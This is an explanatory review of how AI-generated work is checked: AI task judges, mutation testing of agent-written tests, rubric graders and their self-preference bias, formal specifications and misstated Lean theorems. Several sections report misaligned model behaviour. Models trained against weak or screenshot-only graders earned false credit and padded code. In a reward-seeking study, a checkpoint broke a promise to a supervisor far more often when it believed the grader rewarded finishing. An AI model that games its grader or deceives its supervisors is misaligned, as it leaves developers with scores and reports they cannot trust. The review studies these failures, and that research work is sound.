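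Developers who train models on tens of thousands of tasks can't have engineers read them all. *The Verification Horizon* describes an AI judge that the Qwen team built to review tasks instead. The judge explores the project's files, runs commands and reads the tests, then gives separate verdicts on whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The team compared the majority vote of several runs with human labels.

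The judge was much better at assessing whether an instruction was clear than whether the tests matched it. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, reached 95 percent on clarity. On the match between instruction and tests it reached 81 percent, and only when the judge could also see the original fix. Judging clarity mostly requires reading the instruction, but judging the tests requires working out which behaviours they would accept. The team also found that tasks a model never solved were much more often bad tasks than those it solved regularly. OpenAI's audit also started from tasks that models had trouble solving.

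Mutation testing directly measures how many faulty programs a set of tests accepts. The tester makes many copies of a correct program and puts a fault into each, which makes it a "mutant". A set of tests "kills" a mutant if some test that passes on the correct program fails on the mutant, and the share of mutants killed measures how strong the tests are. Suppose a correct function returns only the numbers that occur once in a list, and a mutant drops repeated numbers only if they are next to each other. A test that expects [1,3] from [1,2,2,3] passes on both programs, so the mutant survives. A test that expects [1,3,4] from [1,2,3,2,4] kills the mutant, because the mutant keeps both 2s.

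*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to measure how well coding agents write tests. It pairs each of 165 open-source command-line programs with a detailed specification and an average of 74 mutants, each violating one requirement. Given only the specification, the agents had to write a complete set of tests. In a separate exercise, the same models wrote the program from the same specification.

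| Model | Mutants killed by its tests | Its tests that pass on the correct program | Reference tests passed by its own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

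The best models could build most of what the specification described, and nearly all their tests were correct, but those tests missed about half of the mutants. Unclear specifications don't explain the misses, because when the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct program to experiment with, the share of mutants it killed rose only from 37.7 to 38.1 percent.

Many of the tests covered the main function and left out combinations. One program searches source code and accepts several files at once, and its mutant ignores the second file. Claude Opus 5 tested it with two files and killed the mutant, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with one and missed it. Other tests ran the faulty feature but checked its output too loosely. A mutant of the same program produced a script for the wrong command shell. Claude Opus 5 requested the script but checked only that it was long and mentioned the program's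 commands, and the wrong script met both conditions. The models also tended to miss the same faults. Pooling the tests of three models killed 59 percent of the mutants, compared with 54 percent for Claude Opus 5 alone.

These tests might not miss half of the faults in real software, because Egashira and colleagues deliberately made their mutants hard to catch. The median program has 679 reference tests, but 73 percent of the mutants fail exactly one. Many real faults are cruder. The reference tests catch every mutant only because the researchers discarded the ones those tests missed. No human testers took part, so the results don't show how agents compare with people. The study also treats the existing program as correct, including any bugs, so a mutant counts as faulty if it differs from that program, whether or not a user would mind.

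Still, the results are a reason for caution about letting agents check their own work. The specifications in the study were much more detailed than usual. When the researchers replaced them with the developers' own documentation for 30 programs, the share of mutants killed by GPT-5.6 Sol's tests fell from 25.5 to 4 percent.

### How far experts can stand for intent

METR and OpenAI treat an expert's verdict as the truth about a change or a test, but experts often disagree. METR's maintainers rejected 32 percent of the human-written changes, although on average they rated those changes 90 percent of the way to acceptable, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about the last details. Because only one maintainer reviewed each change, the study can't separate differences between maintainers from the effects of changes in standards since the merge or the lack of automatic checks. METR adds that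 standards may change again as agents write and review more of the code.

Tests are no easier to judge than accepted work. Three engineers reviewed every task before it entered SWE-bench Verified, yet a later group found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 500. The later group had at least six reviewers per task, and OpenAI had already identified the tasks that a strong model kept failing. Those failures helped because an unstated requirement in a test is much easier to notice after it has made a reasonable solution fail.

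A past merge does not guarantee quality either. Cognition reports that in 80 percent of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Reviews often revealed unusual cases that the merged changes handled wrongly, and an AI agent found a security vulnerability in one of the changes. METR's maintainers may have been right to reject some of the human-written changes. If so, dividing by 0.68 overcorrects, and the share of acceptable AI changes is lower than METR's adjusted figure.

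Experts also have to decide which unwritten requirements a system should have inferred. OpenAI calls a prompt underspecified if the tests enforce something that an agent couldn't reasonably infer. Cognition aims to test unstated requirements, on the grounds that a good engineer would infer them from the prompt and the surrounding code. Both companies accept that tests can enforce what can reasonably be inferred, but this principle settles few hard cases. It doesn't settle the blocker about multi-line warnings, for example. The prompt said to use the new function for every warning, and a maintainer can fairly say that this covers all the lines. An engineer auditing the check could just as fairly object that both versions print the same text and that the prompt never mentioned future changes to the function.

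More reviewers would reduce the noise in such verdicts, but they can't supply information that none of them has. Maintainers are good judges of what a project needs because it is their own, but they wouldn't have that knowledge of the project of the analyst with the faulty measurements. A panel of maintainers might well unanimously approve the function that keeps one copy of each number, because they couldn't tell from "remove duplicates" that she wanted every copy of a repeated number removed.

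## Studies of graders that judge the work

Fixed tests can check that a web page loads without errors, but they cannot determine whether the page is ugly or confusing, whether a legal answer is clear, or whether medical advice is helpful. Developers who need to check thousands of such results use graders, which are people or AI models that judge the work. Cognition's FrontierCode, for instance, uses AI graders for code style.

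*The Verification Horizon* sets out three criteria for a good check. It should be cheap at the scale training requires, faithful to what the user wants, and robust, so that its verdicts stay right when a model trains against it. According to the Qwen team, most checks meet only two. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover little of the intent, while expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too expensive. AI graders are cheap and faithful, but models learn to exploit them. This classification is rough, because experts' judgments are also inconsistent, as METR's maintainers showed, and the faithfulness of AI graders varies considerably with the kind of work.

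### From a rubric to a score

An AI model asked whether a piece of work is good has to decide what "good" means. A rubric leaves less to the model's judgment by giving it a written list of criteria to apply one by one. Suppose the analyst with the faulty measurements wants a one-page note about them for a colleague. She writes three weighted criteria: the note lists every repeated number (weight 5), it explains why a repeat indicates a fault (weight 3), and it is longer than a page (weight −2). The last weight is negative because she doesn't want a longer note. An AI model then reads the note and answers yes or no to each criterion.

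Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard formula for turning these answers into a score between 0 and 1:

score = (weights of wanted features present + weights of unwanted features absent) / sum of all weights

The formula ignores minus signs. A one-page note that lists the numbers but explains nothing scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A blank page scores 0.2 because it is within the length limit.

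Graders can also mark each criterion separately. In *The Verification Horizon*, AI models graded 671 web-page tasks with an average of 25.9 criteria each, covering function, content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. The graders saw the source code and screenshots and marked each criterion from 0 to 10. The Qwen team then compared the resulting ranking of eight models with a ranking based on human judgements. The reported correlations imply that the two rankings agreed on the order of 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models.

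The same graders had a "battle agreement" with people of only 34 to 41 percent. The paper doesn't define this term, but it is presumably the share of comparisons between two pages on which the grader and the human agreed. A grader can rank models well and still be unreliable on a single page, because errors that favour neither model cancel out over many comparisons. Here there were 15,698, or about 560 for each pair of models. Training depends on judgements of single results, so a good ranking is weak evidence that a grader is suitable for training.

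Writing the criteria is itself difficult. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that experts' standards in healthcare, law, education, finance and research are largely implicit and hard to turn into explicit criteria without losing the knowledge behind them.

More detailed instructions don't always help, either. In another of the Qwen team's experiments, an AI evaluator picked the best of up to four versions of a program, and its choices were checked against the project's own tests. Several rounds of new instructions, such as a ban on repairing a program's bugs before grading it, raised its accuracy from 57.9 to 67.4 percent. Adding long lists of forbidden commands and further procedures then reduced it to 59.6 percent. That drop is about eight of the 104 tasks, so chance may explain part of it.

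### A grader that sends work back

Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a commercial pipeline in which a developer supplies a rubric and a description of the desired result, and an agent produces a first version. A second AI model grades that version in a separate context window, so the grader doesn't see the agent's reasoning. The grader gives a verdict on each criterion and explains any failures, and the agent uses the explanations to revise its work. The loop ends when the grader judges that the work meets the rubric or when it reaches the limit on rounds, which is three by default and twenty at most.

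Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, work through an example for Anthropic in which an agent has to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, covering seven topics. One topic in the task is simply "Named-operator economics", but the rubric requires a charging company's net profit or loss from its most recent annual or quarterly report, cited from the filing itself.

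The first draft failed on two topics. It gave no figure for demand charges, the fees a site pays for its peak power use, and its source for the losses of the charging company EVgo was a news article. The second draft cited a press release that EVgo had filed with the US securities regulator, and the grader rejected that too. The third draft cited EVgo's annual report and passed about 13 minutes after the start.

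However, the grader appears to have accepted an outdated figure. The run took place in May 2026, but the grader accepted a loss of $126.7 million, which was for 2024. EVgo's annual report for 2025 would have been due by then, so the brief almost certainly didn't use the most recent report. If so, this was a false pass on the criterion that had caused both earlier rejections.

Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader's default failure is to approve everything. If the rubric only requires the brief to cover demand charges, the grader can find a paragraph about them and pass the brief without opening a source. They therefore recommend requiring evidence for each verdict, and under their rubric the grader must find every quotation on the cited page. Such evidence would not have exposed the outdated report, because a quotation from an old report can be accurate.

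Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the feature raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop in the company's tests. It also recommends the feature for subjective qualities, such as whether a text matches a brand's voice. The announcement doesn't explain how the company judged success.

### Agreement with experts outside programming

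In *LexRubric* (2026), an AI grader and three legal experts applied the same rubrics to answers on legal tasks. The grader agreed with the experts on 79 percent of items on average. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59. Chance alone would therefore have produced agreement on about half of the items, since (0.79 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) is close to 0.59.

*FrontierFinance* (2026) reports that an AI grader's scores had a correlation of 0.20 with experts' grades without a rubric and 0.63 with one, still below the 0.97 that human graders reached with the lead expert. When the human graders disagreed, it was usually about whether a financial model was built so that someone else could verify and maintain it, and rarely about whether the numbers were right.

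Results in medicine depend on the task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks, such as extracting information from records, and 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports. On complex reasoning, AI graders agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. But where physicians disagree among themselves, their verdicts are a poor standard for testing a grader.

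Even when graders agree closely, they can miss a problem that their shared rubric doesn't cover. A lawyer and an AI grader might agree on every item for an answer that the client finds useless, because no item covers whether the client can act on it. Repeating the grading won't reveal this, and it may not reveal ordinary errors either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with people's scores.

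### Graders that favour their own work

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used 12 models as both authors and graders. They chose criteria that a program can verify, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a given test, so each verdict had a known right answer. For each grader, they calculated

self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on its own work / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' work

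where each rate is the share of failed criteria that the grader wrongly marks as met. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, eight of the 12 models had a ratio clearly above 1. For the two Claude models it was between 1.7 and 1.8, and for GPT-5 it was about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, so a strong bias can exist even when errors are rare.

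The ratio doesn't show why a model passes its own failures. The model may prefer its own style, or it may misread a problem the same way when grading a program as it did when writing it. Either way, the person relying on the grade gets a false pass.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points too high. Some models, including Llama 4 Maverick, graded their own answers more strictly than other models' answers. These figures are less certain than those for programming because the reference was a majority vote of five AI graders, not doctors' judgments. On the verifiable criteria, a majority vote of graders from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

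Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop AI judges from favouring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8 percent, although the researchers had expected it to increase. Removing the rubric also made little difference, and seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers.

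The grader in Nowicki and Bhat's example runs on the same model as the writer. A separate context window keeps the writer's reasoning from influencing it, but the two may still miss the same problems. Using a grader from another model family would be a simple precaution.

### Training against a rubric

A grader's error rate can rise once a model trains against it, as with Egashira and colleagues' deliberately flawed checkers. Mahmoud and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions. A weak, cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, provided the rewards in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, provided them in others. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria on which an answer had newly earned credit and had three leading models grade them again. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models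 rejected it.

With the weak grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on scientific ones. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend. Before training, only about 10 percent of the weak grader's verdicts on medical answers were wrongly favourable. That figure is a share of all verdicts, not of new credits, but a developer who saw it would have had little warning of what happened in training.

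The scores the weak grader gave kept rising until the end of training or close to it. But the model trained with that grader peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In the analyst's case, a grader might credit a note that lists only some of the repeated numbers when the criterion requires all of them. It might also credit an explanation that the note only hints at, or accept general remarks about faulty measurements in place of the specific reason. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

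Using a stronger grader did not make up for what the rubric left out. Leading models still rated the answers of a model trained with that grader above the untrained model's when they used the rubric, but below them when they judged without it. Training had mainly improved completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined. Most of the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, so a longer answer with more claims had more chances to score. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation service, where the attributes missing from the proxy declined as the system optimised the others. Both sets of verdicts came from AI models, though, so the comparison doesn't show which answers doctors or scientists would prefer.

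*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the general problem as a sum:

grader's score = true quality + bias + random error

A grader may be biased towards long answers, flattery or answers that declare their own success. Training can raise the score through any of these without improving quality. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) made this harder by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. They got the best results when they dropped 30 to 50 percent of the criteria.

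### Long code and graders that use a browser

*The Verification Horizon* describes how models exploited graders that saw only source code and screenshots. During training, the models wrote more and more styling and script code, which raised their scores. The paper plots the growth in code length but gives no figure for it in the text. A screenshot shows only one state of a page, so the grader has to infer from the code whether a menu opens or a form rejects a missing address, and it can mistake extra code for extra functionality.

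The Qwen team's alternative is a grader that operates the page. An AI model first reads the task, the criteria and information about the page, then plans actions such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form. A program carries them out in a live browser and records what happens. Another model then grades frames from the recording together with the source code. Reinforcement learning with this grader led to higher test scores than with the two graders that relied on static evidence, and code length stayed stable.

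The team also had a Qwen model build four versions of each page, then trained the model further on versions that the browser grader selected. The model's score on a benchmark judged by people rose from 78 to 84. On an automated benchmark it rose from 1509 to 1545, although repeated evaluations of the same model on that benchmark could differ by up to 30 points. The team doesn't report the same experiment with a screenshot grader or with randomly chosen examples, so these gains can't be credited to the browser alone.

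Operating the page makes the check more faithful, but the grader plans all its actions before it starts, so it can't follow up on something odd that appears halfway through. The team adds that neither kind of grader is good at judging qualities such as the smoothness of an animation or the overall polish of a design.

### A reward for playfulness that produced goblins

A bias in a reward can be too small to notice in any single answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one through several generations of ChatGPT. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often and "gremlin" 52 percent more often. The increase was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This setting produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

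OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy language. When the company compared answers to the same tasks, those with "goblin" or "gremlin" received higher rewards in 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined. Nobody had intended to encourage creature metaphors, but they were one way of sounding playful, and the reward made them more likely.

Although the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without it. According to OpenAI, this happened because developers reused some of the model's answers as training examples, and later models learned the habit from them. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent Codex to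 suppress mentions of goblins.

Checking answers one at a time would hardly have helped, because a single mention of a goblin is harmless and the fault appeared only across many answers. It was easy to trace because a computer can count a word. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident advice, the overconfidence could spread in the same way and be much harder to find.

### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

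The goblins could have spread without any model having an idea of what its grader liked. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for models that do act on their idea of what the grader likes. Such models are hard to detect because they behave like models that serve the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict. They took four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that developed its capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two versions of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. In one version, the documents said that the grader preferred, for example, double quotation marks in code and that users preferred single ones. In the other version, the preferences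 were reversed. Either style works equally well, so a difference between the versions shows whose preference the model follows:

gap = R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double)

R is the share of programs that use double quotation marks. A positive gap means the model follows the grader. For their main results, the researchers used the logarithm of the odds instead of the raw share, so that rates near 0 or 100 percent stay comparable. They repeated the test with other coding styles and with OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law in place of the users.

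Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models sided more with the grader over users, the leadership or the law as training went on. Their preferences between parties other than the grader changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

Another experiment set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing and leadership that wanted honesty. The other version swapped these preferences.

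| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise at a rate close to this 87 percent before it had learned from any documents. Learning that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty hardly changed the rate, but learning that the grader favoured honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. A better rubric might therefore improve such a model's behaviour only where the model expects someone to apply it.

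These results come from one training run of an older model, mostly on short programming tasks, and users normally receive models that have also had safety training. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four evaluations its results suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

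### Users as judges

The user knows things that no grader can find in the request. In one conversation from *The Verification Horizon*, a user corrected a coding assistant with "Not the button on the list, but the button text in the popup". The Qwen team collected 125,528 such sessions between an assistant and senior software engineers at their company. An AI model labelled each reply by whether it approved or disapproved of the assistant's previous step. Excluding opening requests, 76.6 percent of replies were neutral, 20.0 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive.

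The team then trained a model to favor steps that users liked and avoid steps they disliked. Compared with ordinary training on example conversations, this raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2 to 59.8 percent, and on an internal programming benchmark from 14.8 to 28.1 percent. Simply discarding the disliked steps made results worse, probably because even a step that annoys the user contains useful work. The gains show that complaints contain information about how to write working code, but the benchmarks don't measure whether users were happier with the new model.

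Users can judge only what they notice. Someone who tried the tables in Ma and colleagues' experiment could have dragged every column without discovering that the library behind them was unused. Human judges have missed simpler tricks, as in an early experiment Rogero recounts, where a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball fooled a human observer by hovering in front of it. Most neutral replies in the Qwen data are hard to interpret, because a satisfied user and one who has overlooked a fault may both move on to the next request.

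The labelling model judged 98.9 percent of the users' evaluations to be reasonable, but this is limited evidence that the evaluations were right. The team had removed the assistant's reasoning and most of its tools' output from the conversations, so the labelling model often couldn't check whether the code worked. The users were senior engineers, who probably notice more faults in code than most people.

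Users may also approve of an answer because it flatters them or sounds confident. Flattery had little chance to influence the Qwen data, since users rarely gave praise and most of the useful signal came from complaints. A service that trains on ratings or on how long people keep talking would be more exposed. But users don't always like a chatbot that tries to charm them. OpenAI began its first investigation of ChatGPT's verbal habits, which uncovered the goblin habit, after users complained that the chatbot had become oddly overfamiliar.

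## Studies of formal specifications and machine-checked proofs

A machine-checked proof covers all of a program's possible inputs, while even thousands of tests leave most of them untried. The programmer describes in a formal language what the program must do, and a tool called a verifier looks for a proof that the program always meets this description.

Somebody has to write a formal specification, and it can be wrong like any other specification. Lahiri (2024) reports in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that GPT-4 wrote both a program and a formal specification for a request to remove duplicates. The program provably met the specification, but both were based on the wrong reading of the request, which was to keep one copy of each number. The program was therefore proved to return a wrong answer for every list with a repeated number.

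### From single tests to full specifications

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri arranges formal specifications by how much of the intent they can cover. Even a single test counts as a formal specification, because a machine can check it.

| Form | Example | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The numbers shared by [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] must be [2,3] | The one in the test |
| Code contract | A line in the program that reports an error if the result contains a number missing from either list | Every input that occurs in use |
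| Logical contract | A formula about all possible lists, which a verifier proves | Every possible input |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description of a data format, from which a tool generates the program that reads it | Every possible input |

Logical contracts need a language such as Dafny, in which programmers write the specification alongside the program. Lahiri's example of the last form is 3DGen, in which AI agents translated the published standards for 20 network formats into a specialised notation. Existing tools then generated programs that provably followed the translation, so any mistake the agents made in reading a standard would carry over into the program.

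### Measuring a specification with altered answers

A specification is sound if it accepts every correct result, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. (For a proof checker, "sound" means nearly the opposite, that it accepts no false proof.) An unsound specification causes false rejections, and an incomplete one causes false passes. A specification that every result satisfies is sound but useless, because it detects no errors.

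Lahiri estimates both properties from tests, without needing a program. The specification should accept each test's input with its correct output. A tool then alters the output in up to five ways and calculates

completeness = altered outputs that the specification rejects / all altered outputs

One of the specifications, written by GPT-4, was for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It had two conditions:

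- x is in the result ⇒ x is in both lists
- no element occurs twice in the result

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification strong, their highest rating, but it scored only 0.6 for completeness. For the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the correct result is [4,5]. The specification accepts that and rejects [6], but it also accepts [4] and [5]. An empty list satisfies it for any inputs, so a program that always returned one would pass verification. The first condition keeps wrong elements out of the result but doesn't require every shared element to be in it. Changing "implies" (⇒) to "if and only if" (⇔) adds that requirement.

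The experts had overrated at least two more specifications. One, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the answer be at least as large as every difference, so it would accept 1,000 for [1,5].

Apart from such exceptions, the scores agreed with the experts' labels. But the tool handled only 64 of the 153 specifications, and its verdicts depend on the tests. Three specifications that the experts had labelled strong failed the soundness check because someone had miscopied the expected outputs, giving the cube of 5 as 25, for example. A high completeness score also means little unless the altered outputs resemble mistakes that people and models make.

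### Asking the user about inputs where programs disagree

Only the user can settle which outputs are correct. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two universities, tries to find out with as few questions as possible. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It gives each test the score

score = smaller group / larger group

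where the groups are the programs that pass and those that fail. With ten candidates, a test that five pass scores 1, a test that nine pass scores 1/9 and a test that all ten pass scores 0. TiCoder asks the user about the highest-scoring test first, because either answer will eliminate many candidates. For a function that should accept two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, it might ask whether "aa_bb_cc" is acceptable. If the user says no, every program that accepts it drops out.

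*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. Each did three small tasks, one without TiCoder and one with each of its two versions. In each task, participants were given four faulty programs and a correct one, and had to say whether any program was right, and which. Without TiCoder, 40 percent of their judgements were correct. This rose to 84 percent when TiCoder first showed them two tests with their outputs and asked whether each output was right. When participants had to supply the outputs themselves, 64 percent of their judgements were correct, which is not a statistically significant improvement on 40 percent.

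The answers to one question suggest why recognising an output is easier than producing it. The task was to find the smallest number missing from the list [1,2,4,6], counting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had suggested it. A wrong reply makes TiCoder eliminate the correct program.

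Each percentage comes from about 15 judgements. Part of the improvement must come from the shorter list of programs that remained after the questions. The participants also received the intent in writing, so the study shows that they could recognise someone else's intent more reliably. It did not test whether the questions helped them express their own. TiCoder generates questions only where candidate programs disagree, so if all ten programs kept one copy of each repeated number, no question would reveal that the user wanted every copy removed.

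### Two readings of the same text

Verification can produce a similar false agreement when the program and the specification are based on the same reading of the request. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had one model turn the entry criteria for clinical trials, such as age limits, into a formal specification, and a second model write a program to apply them. When both received the same list of criteria, already extracted from the text, the program passed verification at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, but this did not test whether the list was right.

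Maji then had the two models read the original text separately. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the program met the specification in only 54 of 91 cases (59.3 percent). With a newer pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, the figure was 34.4 percent. Some of this disagreement comes from the design, because Maji told the first model to keep to the wording and the second to infer limits that the text only implied. There were also no reference answers to show which model was right. But a project that uses a single reading cannot detect such disagreement at all. In another case, a weaker model's program passed because it called the specification to get its answer.

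### Faults outside the proof

A proof can also be valid for a sensible specification while the system around it fails. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that spread data or computation over several servers. Such systems are hard to get right because messages may be lost or repeated and servers may crash at any moment. In more than eight months of searching, they found no mistakes in how the systems implemented their protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. Mature unverified systems have many such mistakes.

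They did find 16 other bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, and nine of these made servers crash or hang. One server crashed when only part of a client's request arrived, because the engineers had assumed that requests always arrive in one piece. In the satisfaction argument, this is a false assumption K about the world. Another server ran out of memory inside code generated from the verified program, because the proof had not covered memory use.

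Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make the tools approve incorrect programs. The last two were in specifications. In one, a client's check tested a condition that was already known to be true, so it could never fail. The other involved repeated messages. If a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter and the network delivers the message twice, the server should add 1 only once. The system did this, but its specification didn't require it, so the program still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correct behaviour didn't include this guarantee. They added a comment to say so.

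A more recent example is zlib, a widely used data compression library. According to slides from Lean (2026), the project behind a programming language that also checks proofs, an AI model rewrote zlib in Lean and proved the result correct. The theorem on the slides states that compressing any data within a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy that theorem, so the project still needed the library's ordinary tests, which the new version passed.

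The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* on kirancodes.me reports the results of testing a verified zlib with unusual inputs. The verified code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, but there were two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the unverified software that every Lean program depends on. The other could stop the program from working, and the post attributes it to a missing specification.

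### Theorems that did not state the intended problem

Before a mathematical problem can be proved in Lean, someone has to translate it into a formal statement. Lean's proof checker verifies only that the proof establishes that statement. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes a competition problem that requires one possible solution, while its formal version requires an additional one. Both versions are correct and provable, so a successful proof doesn't reveal that they differ.

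Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and the rule a − b + b = a fails for a = 2 and b = 3. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five collections of formal problems, with their variants, for such errors. Their tools raised 4,833 warnings and proved a defect in 398 cases. The variants overlap, and half of the 398 cases involve statements assumed without proof in a single collection, so these numbers are not error rates.

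A misstatement can make a problem impossible or too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 statements that nobody could prove as written. The provers solved none of them, but after corrections one solved three and the other solved two. Only statements that are weaker than intended lead to false passes, and correcting those lowered the provers' scores.

The best estimate of how often each kind of mismatch happens comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind-led collection of 7,559 statements in Lean. An audit of 100 of them found 14 that did not match their source. Of these, seven were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were unprovable and three were weaker than intended. The true number of mismatches could be higher, and half of the sample consisted of simpler supporting statements, so the rate for research problems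 may differ.

Contributors have corrected 291 misstatements in the whole collection. One was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5. In Lean, a polynomial also has a coefficient for x³, x⁴ and every higher power, and these are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial fitted the definition until someone limited it to powers up to the highest one present. Of the 291 misstatements, 39 came from the source, which had left a convention unstated or contained an error.

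Misstatements matter most when someone announces that a computer has solved an open problem. In November 2025, Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, told a forum of Lean users that an AI system called Aristotle had proved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct. According to an account quoted on Hacker News, Erdős had posed the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known result. The proof was valid for the problem as printed in those two papers, but not for the harder one Erdős intended. For Erdős problem 480, the mathematician John Baez writes that Aristotle found a trivial proof because of an error in the formal statement, which required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

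An automatic search for proofs disproportionately solves problems that have been misstated in a way that makes them easy. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 open problems are misstated in this way, and that a prover solves all of those and 1 percent of the rest. About three-quarters of its 40 proofs will then be of misstated problems, although these make up only 3 percent of the collection. To find misstatements, *Formal Conjectures* regularly runs AI provers on its statements and has people inspect any that are proved or disproved. These inspections mostly find misstatements.

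### Finding requirements that no test protects

*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a tool that looks for parts of a software project's written goal that its tests or specifications don't cover. The tool uses fixed rules to check that the tests pass and that the code matches the written specifications. An AI reviewer then goes through each statement in the goal and lists what is missing.

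Grabowski's example is a number-guessing game. When all 43 tests passed, the reviewer identified three gaps. The goal required the game to keep nothing between runs and never use the network, but no test would have failed if a later change had broken either rule. The third gap was that the specifications omitted behaviour described in the goal, including a message for the player. After a revision, 46 tests passed, but the reviewer found that none checked whether the secret number varied, so a game that always chose the same number would have passed. After one more revision, the reviewer found no further gaps.

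The last gap had probably been there from the beginning, which would mean the reviewer missed it the first time. Grabowski, who built the tool, reports results only for this small game, and the same AI model wrote the specifications and reviewed the result. He doesn't say how many gaps the reviewer misses or wrongly reports.

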